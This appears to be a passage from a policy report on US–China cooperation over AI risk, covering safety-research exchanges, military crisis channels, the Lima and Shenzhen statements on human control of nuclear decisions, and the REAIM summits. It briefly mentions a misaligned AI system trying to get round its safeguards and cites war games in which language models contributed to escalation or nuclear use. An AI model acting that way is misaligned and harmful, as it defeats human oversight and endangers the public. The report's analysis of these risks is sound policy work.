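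RAND recommends staying near the bottom of this table. It suggests that the two countries discuss risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting. It adds that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some. Bucknall and colleagues are more open to technical work and think verification and shared protocols are the most suitable subjects.

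The Joint Verification Experiment is an encouraging precedent for verification research, because each side learned the size of the other's explosion without learning how the bomb worked. But its task was much easier than verifying an agreement on AI would be. The treaty had already set a limit of 150 kilotons, and physicists on both sides agreed that they should measure yield. The United States and China have no comparable limit on AI, and it isn't obvious what they would measure.

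Tests for dangerous skills are the hardest to classify as safe or unsafe to share. The expert meetings that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would cover these tests, and the two governments have planned an exchange on them. Comparing procedures and general results might be fairly safe, but sharing a full set of questions on hacking or biological weapons would be much riskier because a developer could train a model on them.

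RAND also objects that better safety methods may encourage China to move faster, for instance by putting AI that is somewhat safer but still unreliable into its armed forces. This could happen even if the methods teach China nothing about building better models. American officials had a similar worry about Pakistan. The objection has some force, but a government that treated it as decisive would have to prefer that its rival's weapons stay dangerous, and the United States did not take that position in 1962.

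The PAL analogy fits some AI risks much better than others. Protecting a model against theft or unauthorised use is fairly similar to putting a lock on a bomb, and a government might want its rival to have that protection. The analogy is weaker for misalignment, because a misaligned AI system, unlike a bomb, might try to get round its safeguards. No laboratory has a finished device for preventing this that it could describe to a rival.

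### Research that is already public

Much AI safety research is already public, which complicates any attempt to withhold it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of RLHF in 2017, and Chinese companies now use the technique in their models. American and Chinese academics also co-write AI safety papers. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the leading source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

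Refusing to discuss published methods with Chinese officials protects very little. RAND considers the related argument that skilled Chinese researchers will eventually discover most American methods themselves, and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a reason to guard unpublished work, but it can't justify secrecy about published methods such as RLHF.

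If Ding is right about tacit knowledge, however, a paper may leave out failed attempts and the small choices that make a method work on a large model. Experts who met regularly could fill in those gaps, which would make the exchange more useful for safety but also more likely to help a rival improve its capabilities. Defending technical exchanges on the ground that everything is public means accepting that they will transfer little that is new.

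Hecker (2026) wants the United States to protect the areas where it still leads and otherwise engage with China with its "eyes wide open". For AI, officials would need to know which details to protect, and many of the people who know this work for private companies. The scientists at Los Alamos and Mianyang worked in their countries' weapons programmes, so their governments could send them to meet each other. But a security official who wanted to give China more than a published paper on AI safety would probably need help from a company that regards Chinese developers as competitors.

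## How US–China military channels open and close

Anyone who wants to raise AI risk with the Chinese armed forces needs them to attend talks, and China has repeatedly cancelled military talks with the United States, usually over Taiwan. American and Soviet naval officers, by contrast, kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By late 2026 the US–China talks had resumed, and the two governments were negotiating a memorandum on military crises.

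### What each channel does

American and Chinese officers have met under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement since 1998, with interruptions. The agreement committed the two countries to regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, but it set no rules for captains, unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in Hawaii with 18 people on each side. Each delegation presented cases in which it thought the other had behaved dangerously, and the two then discussed them.

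In November 2014, the United States and China agreed on a memorandum setting out rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. It drew on existing international rules for avoiding collisions, and in 2015 the two governments added a section on encounters between aircraft. The memorandum isn't legally binding, but the maritime meetings now review how well each side has kept to it.

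A US defence secretary who needs to speak to Beijing within the hour is better served by the defence telephone link, a secure line between the two defence ministries that came into use in 2008. But a call goes through only if someone agrees to take it, whereas a message on the old Washington–Moscow teleprinter hotline arrived whether or not anyone in Moscow wanted it.

Senior commanders can also use the link. In September 2024 the head of US Indo-Pacific Command used it for a video call with the head of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command, according to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The Southern Theatre Command is one of China's five theatre commands and covers the South China Sea. Theatre commanders direct the forces in their areas, so these calls are the nearest equivalent to the contacts between the American and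 Soviet navies.

Two other channels are meetings between defence officials. One is the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, held about once a year, where a Pentagon deputy assistant secretary meets a general from the Office for International Military Cooperation. That office handles foreign contacts for the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that runs the PLA. Officials use the talks partly to plan the year's other exchanges, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks*.

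The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group first met by video on 28 and 29 October 2020. According to the Pentagon's announcement, carried by Defense-Aerospace, the two sides agreed they needed ways to communicate quickly in a crisis. The Chinese delegation included officers from the Joint Staff Department, the Southern Theatre Command and the foreign contacts office. The group works on how the two militaries should communicate during a crisis, but it is not itself a hotline.

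### How the talks stopped

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where the authorities held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The two countries' maritime agreement, then three years old, provided for scheduled meetings rather than urgent calls, and American officials spent hours trying to reach someone with authority in Beijing.

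Washington also restricted military contacts to show its displeasure. After the collision, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cut back exchanges with the PLA and had the Pentagon review them case by case.

Beijing initiated most of the later interruptions. It suspended military contacts over American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and again in 2010. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it cancelled the theatre commanders' talks, the policy talks and the maritime meetings. The defence ministers still met in Cambodia that November, but had not had another direct exchange by the following autumn.

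In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington said the balloon had been spying, while Beijing called it a civilian airship that had blown off course. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart soon afterwards. The telephone link was working, but the Chinese side refused the call. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

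Secretary of State Antony Blinken proposed restoring the three cancelled dialogues when he visited Beijing in June 2023. Xi rejected the offer, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Substantive’ talks between US, Chinese militaries must resume, Pentagon official says*. American sanctions on Li Shangfu, the new defence minister, gave Beijing another reason to refuse a meeting between ministers.

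A narrower interruption came in July 2024, when China's foreign ministry halted the consultations on arms control and nuclear proliferation that diplomats from the two countries had opened the previous November. The ministry said US arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere for the consultations. Military talks continued, with policy talks in Beijing that September and a meeting of the crisis working group in October.

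Beijing can close one channel and leave others open. In 2024 it broke off nuclear arms control talks, in which Washington wanted China to be more transparent, but kept talks about avoiding accidents. It might drop talks on frontier AI as easily as it dropped the arms control talks, particularly if American officials used them to ask what Chinese laboratories were building.

### The reopening, 2023 to 2025

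Biden and Xi agreed to resume military contacts when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. General CQ Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in late December. The policy talks resumed at the Pentagon in January 2024, and the maritime meetings resumed in April. Austin and Dong Jun, who had replaced Li as defence minister, spoke by video that month and met in Singapore in May.

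In June the two militaries also held the first meeting of a Terms and Translations Working Group, to help each side understand the other's security vocabulary. Talks on AI would need something similar, since "loss of control" has two meanings even in English.

The most senior contact of the year was an August meeting in Beijing between Biden's national security adviser and General Zhang Youxia (White House, *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting*, 2024). As a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, Zhang had far more authority over the PLA than the defence minister did.

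Regular high-level channels had resumed by the end of 2024, according to Pacific Forum's *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook* (2024). They were still not dependable. In November the PLA turned down Austin's request for a meeting, and it later ignored General Brown's request for a call. Officers from both countries still held their annual maritime meeting in Qingdao that November. The Indian research institute MP-IDSA judges in its *China Military Digest September 2025* (2025) that the restored dialogues did not amount to a reliable crisis channel.

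The maritime talks continued after the change of president in Washington. Officers met in Shanghai on 2 and 3 April 2025, during a trade war and in the same week as large Chinese exercises around Taiwan, according to The Independent's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security*.

Ministers took longer to meet. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, said in Singapore that the threat from China was real and could be imminent. Mail.ru News, relaying a report by the Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei*, says that Beijing cited this language when it sidestepped an American proposal for talks that summer. The two sides also disagreed about whether Hegseth should meet Dong, whom Beijing considered his counterpart, or Zhang, whom Washington wanted.

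Hegseth met Dong in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October, a day after Trump met Xi in South Korea. Hegseth announced afterwards that the two had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels", according to TRT World. The wording was odd because such channels already existed. The maritime meetings were 27 years old, and the crisis working group had met at least twice. The next maritime meetings took place in Hawaii in November, and another round of policy talks took place in Washington in December.

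Chinese military contact with the United States can lapse for reasons other than disputes between the two countries. Saunders and King (2026), in *From Pandemic to Purges*, find that purges in the PLA sharply reduced its senior officers' meetings with foreign militaries in general in 2025. An American official who gets no reply may have been refused for political reasons, or may be trying to reach a general whom the party is investigating.

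### Insurance or reward

American officials tend to see military channels as a safeguard that matters most when relations are bad. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, argued in October 2023 that without "habits of communication" the two militaries would be poorly prepared for a crisis. He thought meetings between diplomats could not replace contact between commanders. The Trump administration has taken much the same position. Hegseth said in May 2026 that open military channels reduce the risk of miscalculation and do not mean that either side is surrendering, according to Mail.ru News' *Пентагон*.

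Chinese officials more often present the channels as a product of good relations. When Austin and Dong spoke in April 2024, Wu Qian of the defence ministry called the conversation an important step in carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, according to Tencent News' *国防部:中美防长视频通话对保持两军关系总体稳定具有积极意义*. On this view, the leaders first agree on how the countries should treat each other, and the officers then carry out that understanding. If Washington breaks it, for example by selling arms to Taiwan, the officers have less to talk about.

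Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, spoke in similar terms at a reception for the PLA's anniversary in July 2026. He welcomed the improvement in relations but said it had "not come easily". He then listed four red lines for the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to develop. Robson (2026) reports that Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, told the same audience that communication between the two militaries was stronger than it had been in years.

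The Chinese navy also disagrees with the United States about what makes encounters dangerous. People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025) reports that Chinese officers at the Shanghai talks said American reconnaissance and intensive drills near China were themselves likely to cause miscalculation, and that the safety of ships and aircraft could not be separated from national security. If they are right, talks that make close encounters safer do not address the main problem, and may even help the Americans continue their patrols.

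Some Chinese specialists are closer to the American view, including Zhou Bo, the PLA officer who recommends learning from the Cold War. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the Global Times (2026) that hotlines and procedures for managing risk would help keep peace in the region.

The American case seems stronger for an accident that neither side wants, because a channel that closes whenever relations deteriorate is likely to be closed when one happens. But there is some evidence that political decisions matter more than the meetings. The Pentagon counted 180 dangerous intercepts by Chinese ships and aircraft between 2021 and October 2023. Defense News reported in April 2024 that they had stopped around American forces in November 2023, the month of the Woodside summit. The maritime talks resumed five months later, so they cannot have caused the change. An order from Xi or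 his commanders is a more likely explanation.

Neither government follows its own doctrine consistently. A Pentagon report says China's record of cancellations suggests that it uses military contacts to "punish or reward", but Rumsfeld did something similar in 2001. The report also says Beijing pushed for more contact in 2024, particularly between working-level officials, partly to learn US intentions. Its interest in those intentions gives China a reason to keep some talks going even when it is angry.

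### First meeting or fourth?

Military contacts increased in 2026. The American defence strategy published in January called for a wider range of communication with the PLA. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman responded by telling Washington to stop exaggerating the "China military threat", according to China Daily (2026). But in May Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing, becoming the first Pentagon chief to join a president's trip there since the countries normalised relations in the 1970s, according to Anadolu (2026). Late that summer Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, met General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theatre Command covers the Taiwan Strait.

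The crisis working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Press reports differed on how many times it had met before. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* called the November meeting the first of a group that Trump and Xi had created in September.

The Pentagon described the group's October 2020 meeting as its first and the October 2024 meeting as its second. Chen Xi, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, called the November 2026 meeting the fourth. These counts imply that a third meeting took place between October 2024 and November 2026.

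UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* suggests how the mistake may have arisen. It describes the November meeting both as the group's first and as the first such meeting since China announced the planned memorandum on 26 September. Only the second description fits the official record.

Cynthia Carras, the principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia in the Pentagon's policy office, led the American side. Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the PLA's foreign contacts office, led the Chinese side. They discussed practical ways to communicate and possible additional channels for a crisis, but neither government published details.

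### The planned memorandum

After Xi's state visit to Washington, China's foreign ministry said the two militaries would try to finish a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. American statements after the summit did not mention the memorandum.

In mid-November the South China Morning Post reported that the two militaries were still negotiating the memorandum. According to ABC Color's *Estados Unidos y China negocian un acuerdo para prevenir crisis militares* (2026), which relays the story, the memorandum was Beijing's initiative. Three anonymous sources said that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed over its scope. One source doubted that the Americans could agree on even a "minimally useful" level of commitment, and said the same thing had happened at the September summit.

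This reverses the usual roles, with Beijing seeking a crisis agreement and Washington hesitating. Beijing's interest fits the Chinese doctrine, since the leaders were on good terms and a memorandum would confirm that. Washington's hesitation fits less well with the American idea of insurance, though officials may reasonably object to a document that appears significant but doesn't oblige either side to answer a call.

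The existing groups are also junior. Analysts in World Journal's *美中磋商軍事備忘錄 討論台海、核武應對 卻因這原因進展緩慢* say the groups can handle close encounters between ships and aircraft but not a nuclear emergency or a major crisis over Taiwan, the South China Sea or Korea. A stronger memorandum would have to reach people who can make decisions in such a crisis. Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* notes that the governments have not made public who could activate the new channels or what each side would have to do.

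The two sides had still not announced a finished text by early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Washington had spent months preparing for possible visits to China by Hegseth and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official. Paparo might also go, which would make him the first head of the Pacific command to visit since 2015.

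### Whether the officers discussed AI

The public accounts of the main military meetings in 2026 list these subjects:

| Date and place | Meeting | Reported subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 28–29 May, Hawaii | maritime working group | safety at sea and in the air; how both sides had followed the encounter rules |
| late summer, Victoria, Canada | General Yang and Admiral Paparo | few details; Yang's delegation was attending a conference on regional security |
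| 2–3 November, Washington | crisis working group | practical communication; extra crisis channels; avoiding miscalculation |
| 18–20 November, Shanghai | maritime working group and annual meeting | unsafe encounters; the encounter rules; topics for 2027 |

None of these accounts mentions AI, though they are short and officers may have raised it without saying so in public. The two sides have not published the topics for 2027. Still, nothing in the 2026 accounts suggests that the PLA has become more willing to discuss AI since Gregory Allen complained of its refusals in 2022.

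The maritime talks could cover military AI without much change to their purpose by including incidents with uncrewed boats or aircraft. Officers could discuss a near collision with a drone much as they discuss one with a crewed ship, and ask what the drone's operator had intended.

The two governments hold their AI talks separately from their military talks. In September, China's state broadcaster reported the planned military memorandum and the next round of the AI dialogue as separate results of Xi's visit, according to Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026).

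## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known commitment between the United States and China on military AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed" that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry's English account has the same sentence, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed".

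Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints the American and Chinese accounts together, and they differ more on other AI matters. The American account adds that the leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account mentions no military use of AI apart from nuclear weapons, and it omits the American references to addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists the point about military AI under China's position as well, but only the American account contains it.

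### From the 2022 commitments to Lima

In 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also recommended that the United States discuss with Russia and with China how AI affects crises.

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over, and involvement in, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader before a decision, as well as the actions that carry the decision out.

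The State Department put that wording in the first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI, which other countries could join, but the published version omitted it. The wording reappeared in the document from the September 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, which China did not endorse. Two months later, Xi accepted a sentence that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have found this narrower promise easier to make, but the Seoul document dealt with much besides nuclear weapons, and China could have had other objections to it.

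Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would not explain what had changed since the Woodside meeting a year earlier. In The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said only that the two governments did not have this agreement then and now did, and that reporters could "fill in the gaps". NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that this was the first time China had made such a statement. Xi also complained about American export controls at the meeting, so the dispute over chips did not prevent the statement.

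The Chinese account names Cai Qi, who runs the Communist Party's central office, and Wang Yi, the foreign minister, as attending with Xi. Neither is a soldier, but Xi can commit the PLA himself because he chairs the Central Military Commission. On the American side, Sullivan led the national security staff, so this was a security channel in the same limited sense as Kissinger's talks with Dobrynin. Neither account suggests that military officers from the two countries worked out the sentence together.

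### What the sentence allows

Some headlines made the statement sound like a ban on AI in nuclear forces. For example, *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) describes an agreement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its title suggests a much broader commitment.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communication links through which a state monitors its nuclear weapons, orders their use or withholds them. The decision to use them is one step in that process. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identifies three areas where armed forces use or might use AI: warning of an attack, choosing targets as a situation changes, and helping leaders decide. The Lima sentence permits the use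 of AI in all three.

Early-warning software could sort radar and satellite data faster than people can, which might give a president more time to think. It could also miss a real attack or report a false one, as the partly automated Soviet system did in 1983 when Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A president who ordered a launch because of a false report would still have kept the promise of human control, because a person made the decision.

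Target selection is similar. In a war, software might track an enemy's mobile missile launchers and keep revising the target list. If a leader approves the final list, a person has decided to use the weapons, even if nobody in the room could explain why the software selected one target over another.

Decision support is harder to judge. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes a leader who has a few minutes to choose from a menu of responses drawn up by an algorithm. People under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Such a system would also have little training data, because there have been so few nuclear crises. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which language models contributed to escalation or to nuclear use. A leader who picks the first option on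 the menu has formally made the decision, but the software may have determined the outcome by leaving other options out.

Some of these uses already exist. Kimball quotes the current commander of US nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data. This is compatible with what Biden agreed to in Lima.

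The Lima sentence seems to forbid only automatic retaliation, in which a machine detects an attack and fires back without human approval. Even this is arguable. A leader who feared being killed in a surprise attack could switch the system on during a crisis, with instructions to fire if certain sensors detected nuclear explosions, and claim to have made the decision in advance. Or the system might fire unless an officer stopped it within two minutes. The Pentagon distinguishes a person "in the loop", who must authorise an attack, from one "on the loop", who can only interrupt it, but the Lima sentence doesn't specify which counts as control.

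The 2022 wording would handle most of these cases better because it requires human involvement in the actions that inform a decision. But "involvement" could mean anything from a team of analysts checking every warning against other evidence to one officer glancing at a screen.

### US law and the other nuclear states

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". This principle applies after a president has decided, and does not require human involvement in preparing the information on which the decision rests. A later Congress could repeal the section.

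Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance the next administration would keep to the agreement. But in May 2026 the Trump administration made a stronger commitment than any Biden and Xi had agreed to, telling the NPT review conference that it would keep a person in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The Arms Control Association lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. It lists none by Israel or North Korea. The main texts vary in how much they cover:

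| Date | Text | What people must control | Does it cover the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US, British and French paper | all critical actions in informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | yes |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | the decision to use nuclear weapons | no |
| 2024 | US defence act, section 1638 | the execution of the president's decision | no |
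| November 2025 | Chinese white paper on arms control | "all relevant weapons systems" | unclear |
| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 | nuclear command systems that contain AI | yes |
| February 2026 | Indian statement in Geneva | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | unclear |
| May 2026 | US report to the NPT conference | informing and executing the president's decisions | yes |
| May 2026 | Russian report to the NPT conference | human judgement must be "decisive" in the nuclear field | unclear |

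Britain had also promised unilaterally, in June 2022, to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. Pakistan supports the principle and has urged the other nuclear states to endorse it.

Russia accepts human control but dislikes attempts to specify what it means. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. That is a fair objection, but Russia also objected to "predictability" and "reliability", and a definition without any such terms would provide few criteria for assessing a system.

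On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to move beyond statements with resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear states to "adopt and publish national policies and doctrines" that put human control into practice. Under the resolution, these policies should affirm that command systems containing AI remain under human oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

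No nuclear-armed state voted for the proposal, although most had already accepted the principle of human control, and the American, British and French paper of 2022 had gone about as far on substance. The new demand was that governments publish how they apply the principle. Affirming it at a summit does not commit a government to do this. The nuclear states may have held back partly because a rival could learn something from a detailed doctrine about how warnings reach a leader and who can block an order. They may also have disliked having other countries set the terms.

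### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington tightened its rules on advanced chips. The American account of what they agreed on military AI comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. In the same sentence, he said that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he spoke of a human being involved before either side launched a "major military operation".

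A rule for "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing which truck to attack and a program choosing which ship gets fuel, while a rule for "major" operations could leave both choices to machines once a general had approved the campaign. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised in 2024. In Bessent's first phrase, the AI system makes the decision, with people present in some capacity.

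The Chinese government's account differs from Bessent's. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), following the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's opinion rather than an agreement, and it doesn't mention military decisions. Xi's statement is wider than Bessent's version in one respect, because it could apply to civilian AI.

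Xi had made similar remarks when he visited the White House in September. Xinhua reported him as saying that people must keep control of AI technology and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. The Chinese account of Shenzhen therefore gives no sign that he made a new military commitment there.

Trump's own description was vaguer than either. He told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have at least minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*).

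VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The Lima sentence appears in both governments' accounts in almost identical words, while the evidence for this agreement is one American official's memory of a conversation. Xi may well have agreed to something like it during the talks.

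Military officers also seem to have had little to do with the commitment. Xinhua's Chinese report names four people who joined Xi, none of them from the PLA: Cai Qi, Wang Yi, the vice premier responsible for trade, and the party secretary of Guangdong province. On the American side, the treasury secretary announced the commitment.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Talks on what human control means would fit easily into it. But the declaration set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

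### A cheap promise or a first norm?

The sceptical view of the Lima statement is that the two presidents gave up nothing. Neither country was about to give a computer control of its nuclear weapons, as Sullivan conceded when a reporter asked whether the threat was imminent. Neither had to remove any software or change any procedure, and if one broke the promise, the other would probably never find out.

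A commitment to keep people in control of nuclear decisions is harder to verify than most arms agreements. A government would have to know what software feeds information to a rival's leader and commanders, whether those people can reject the software's advice, and whether they ever do. It would also need some way to tell that nobody had changed the program since the last inspection. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't observe any of this, and few governments would let a rival's inspectors near their nuclear command system.

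Sullivan defended the agreement by saying that "you need to start somewhere" and then build. He worried that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about either subject. A sentence that both could accept would at least give later negotiators a starting point. MacCarthy and Schonander see an advantage in how easy the commitment is to keep, since neither country has to wait for the other to do so.

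Leaders have selfish reasons to keep the decision to launch, because a machine that could start a nuclear war without permission would threaten its owner too. A promise to keep humans in control of that decision may therefore hold up fairly well without inspections. Verification matters much more for early warning and decision support, where commanders have military reasons to rely on AI. Biden and Xi left out those uses.

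The main exception is a state that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind could push such a state towards more automation, or towards a policy of launching as soon as its sensors report an attack. It might also be tempted to automate retaliation, and keeping a promise that required no sacrifice in 2024 would then mean giving up an option it wanted.

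Little has followed the first step in two years. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear states on how to apply or enforce the principle. If Xi accepts Bessent's account of it, the Shenzhen commitment extends the idea from nuclear weapons to other military operations, which would be progress. But it is less precise than the sentence it builds on and exists only as spoken remarks. The Lima statement outlasted the American administration that negotiated it, which is the best evidence so far that it might become a norm. For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about what it restrains.

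Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the missing definitions matter because the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Unless each side specifies which decisions must stay with people, he argued, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He thinks specialists should work out in advance how an AI error could start or widen a war, and says concrete scenarios are still lacking.

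### Defining and checking human control

The Chinese and American governments would first have to agree on definitions. Su and colleagues report that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems. The American definition also covers the infrastructure for monitoring a situation, planning and making decisions. A promise to keep AI out of "nuclear command and control" might therefore bind the two countries differently even if both kept it.

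They want states to keep working out what terms such as "human control" mean. At the same time, nuclear states could identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. The states could then decide what human oversight requires for each nuclear function, and support this with safety standards and reliability tests. They recommend that states start with goals that are easy to reach.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, has the most specific proposals. He wants nuclear states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems that block any step towards nuclear use unless a person approves it. Software that helps detect an attack would have no physical connection to the equipment that launches missiles. States would not use AI to choose targets, either in their nuclear war plans or after a nuclear war had begun.

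The rule on physical separation would probably be the easiest of these to check, because an engineer could in principle trace the wiring. The rule on targets would be very hard to check, because a list of targets looks the same whether a person or a program compiled it. Neither rule would have helped Petrov decide whether to believe a false warning.

For that reason, Kimball also wants states to give up policies that call for an immediate counterattack. A president with six minutes to consider a warning may have little choice but to trust what the screen shows, but with an hour could ask for other evidence. More time would make human control more meaningful without requiring anyone to inspect software. Military planners who expect an enemy to aim at their missiles first would resist this proposal more than the others.

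Reporting would be less intrusive. Resolution 80/23 asks states to publish their policies, and Kimball would have them report regularly on their AI tools and safeguards to a standing group of government experts. In a later article, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also proposes independent audits. An auditor from the same country could examine secret systems without exposing them to a rival, but the rival would then have to trust the auditor's findings. States could still learn something from comparing reports. If one state described three separate human checks on a missile warning and another described none, other states could ask the second to explain the omission.

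Although leaders could make the promise in Lima on their own, they would struggle to define it without their armed forces, because the people who know how a warning travels from a satellite to a president are mostly officers and the engineers who work for them. The two militaries' Terms and Translations Working Group would be a sensible place to start defining "human control", provided the PLA was willing to discuss AI.

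## The REAIM summits and the UN talks on military AI

The promises on nuclear weapons cover only one decision, but armed forces want to use AI for many other purposes, from cyber operations to logistics. Governments have discussed these other uses mainly at the United Nations and at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States both endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, but neither endorsed the third summit's document in 2026.

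### How a summit works

The first summit grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the two-day conference in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain held the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026.

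Most people at a summit do not represent governments. The Spanish Ministry of Defence (2026) counted more than 1,000 participants and about 85 delegations at A Coruña. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Program (Tentative)* gave the general format for delegations as "1 + 2", which normally means a head and two colleagues. If every delegation had kept to that, about three in four participants would have come from companies, universities, campaign groups and international bodies. According to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing was among the speakers, so a Chinese expert could contribute regardless of her government's view of the final text.

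The organisers decide what the outcome document will cover, with advice from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, or UNIDIR (2026), which also ran regional consultations in 2025. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes the plan for A Coruña. Ministers would finalise the text on the second day, and the hosts would announce at the closing session which states had endorsed it. Other states could add their names later.

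Endorsement creates no legal duty, and there are no inspections or penalties. According to the Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the endorsing countries want responsible use of AI to be "higher on the political agenda". An endorsing state could still field an untested autonomous weapon, and the other endorsers could do little more than complain.

### The three documents

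| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Main content | shared concerns; human responsibility for decisions | 20 actions, including one on nuclear weapons | practical steps for armed forces and governments |
| Human control over nuclear use | not mentioned | included | not mentioned |
| Endorsing states | 57 on the official list | 61 | 35 at the close, later 45 |
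| United States | endorsed | endorsed | did not endorse |
| China | endorsed | did not endorse | did not endorse |

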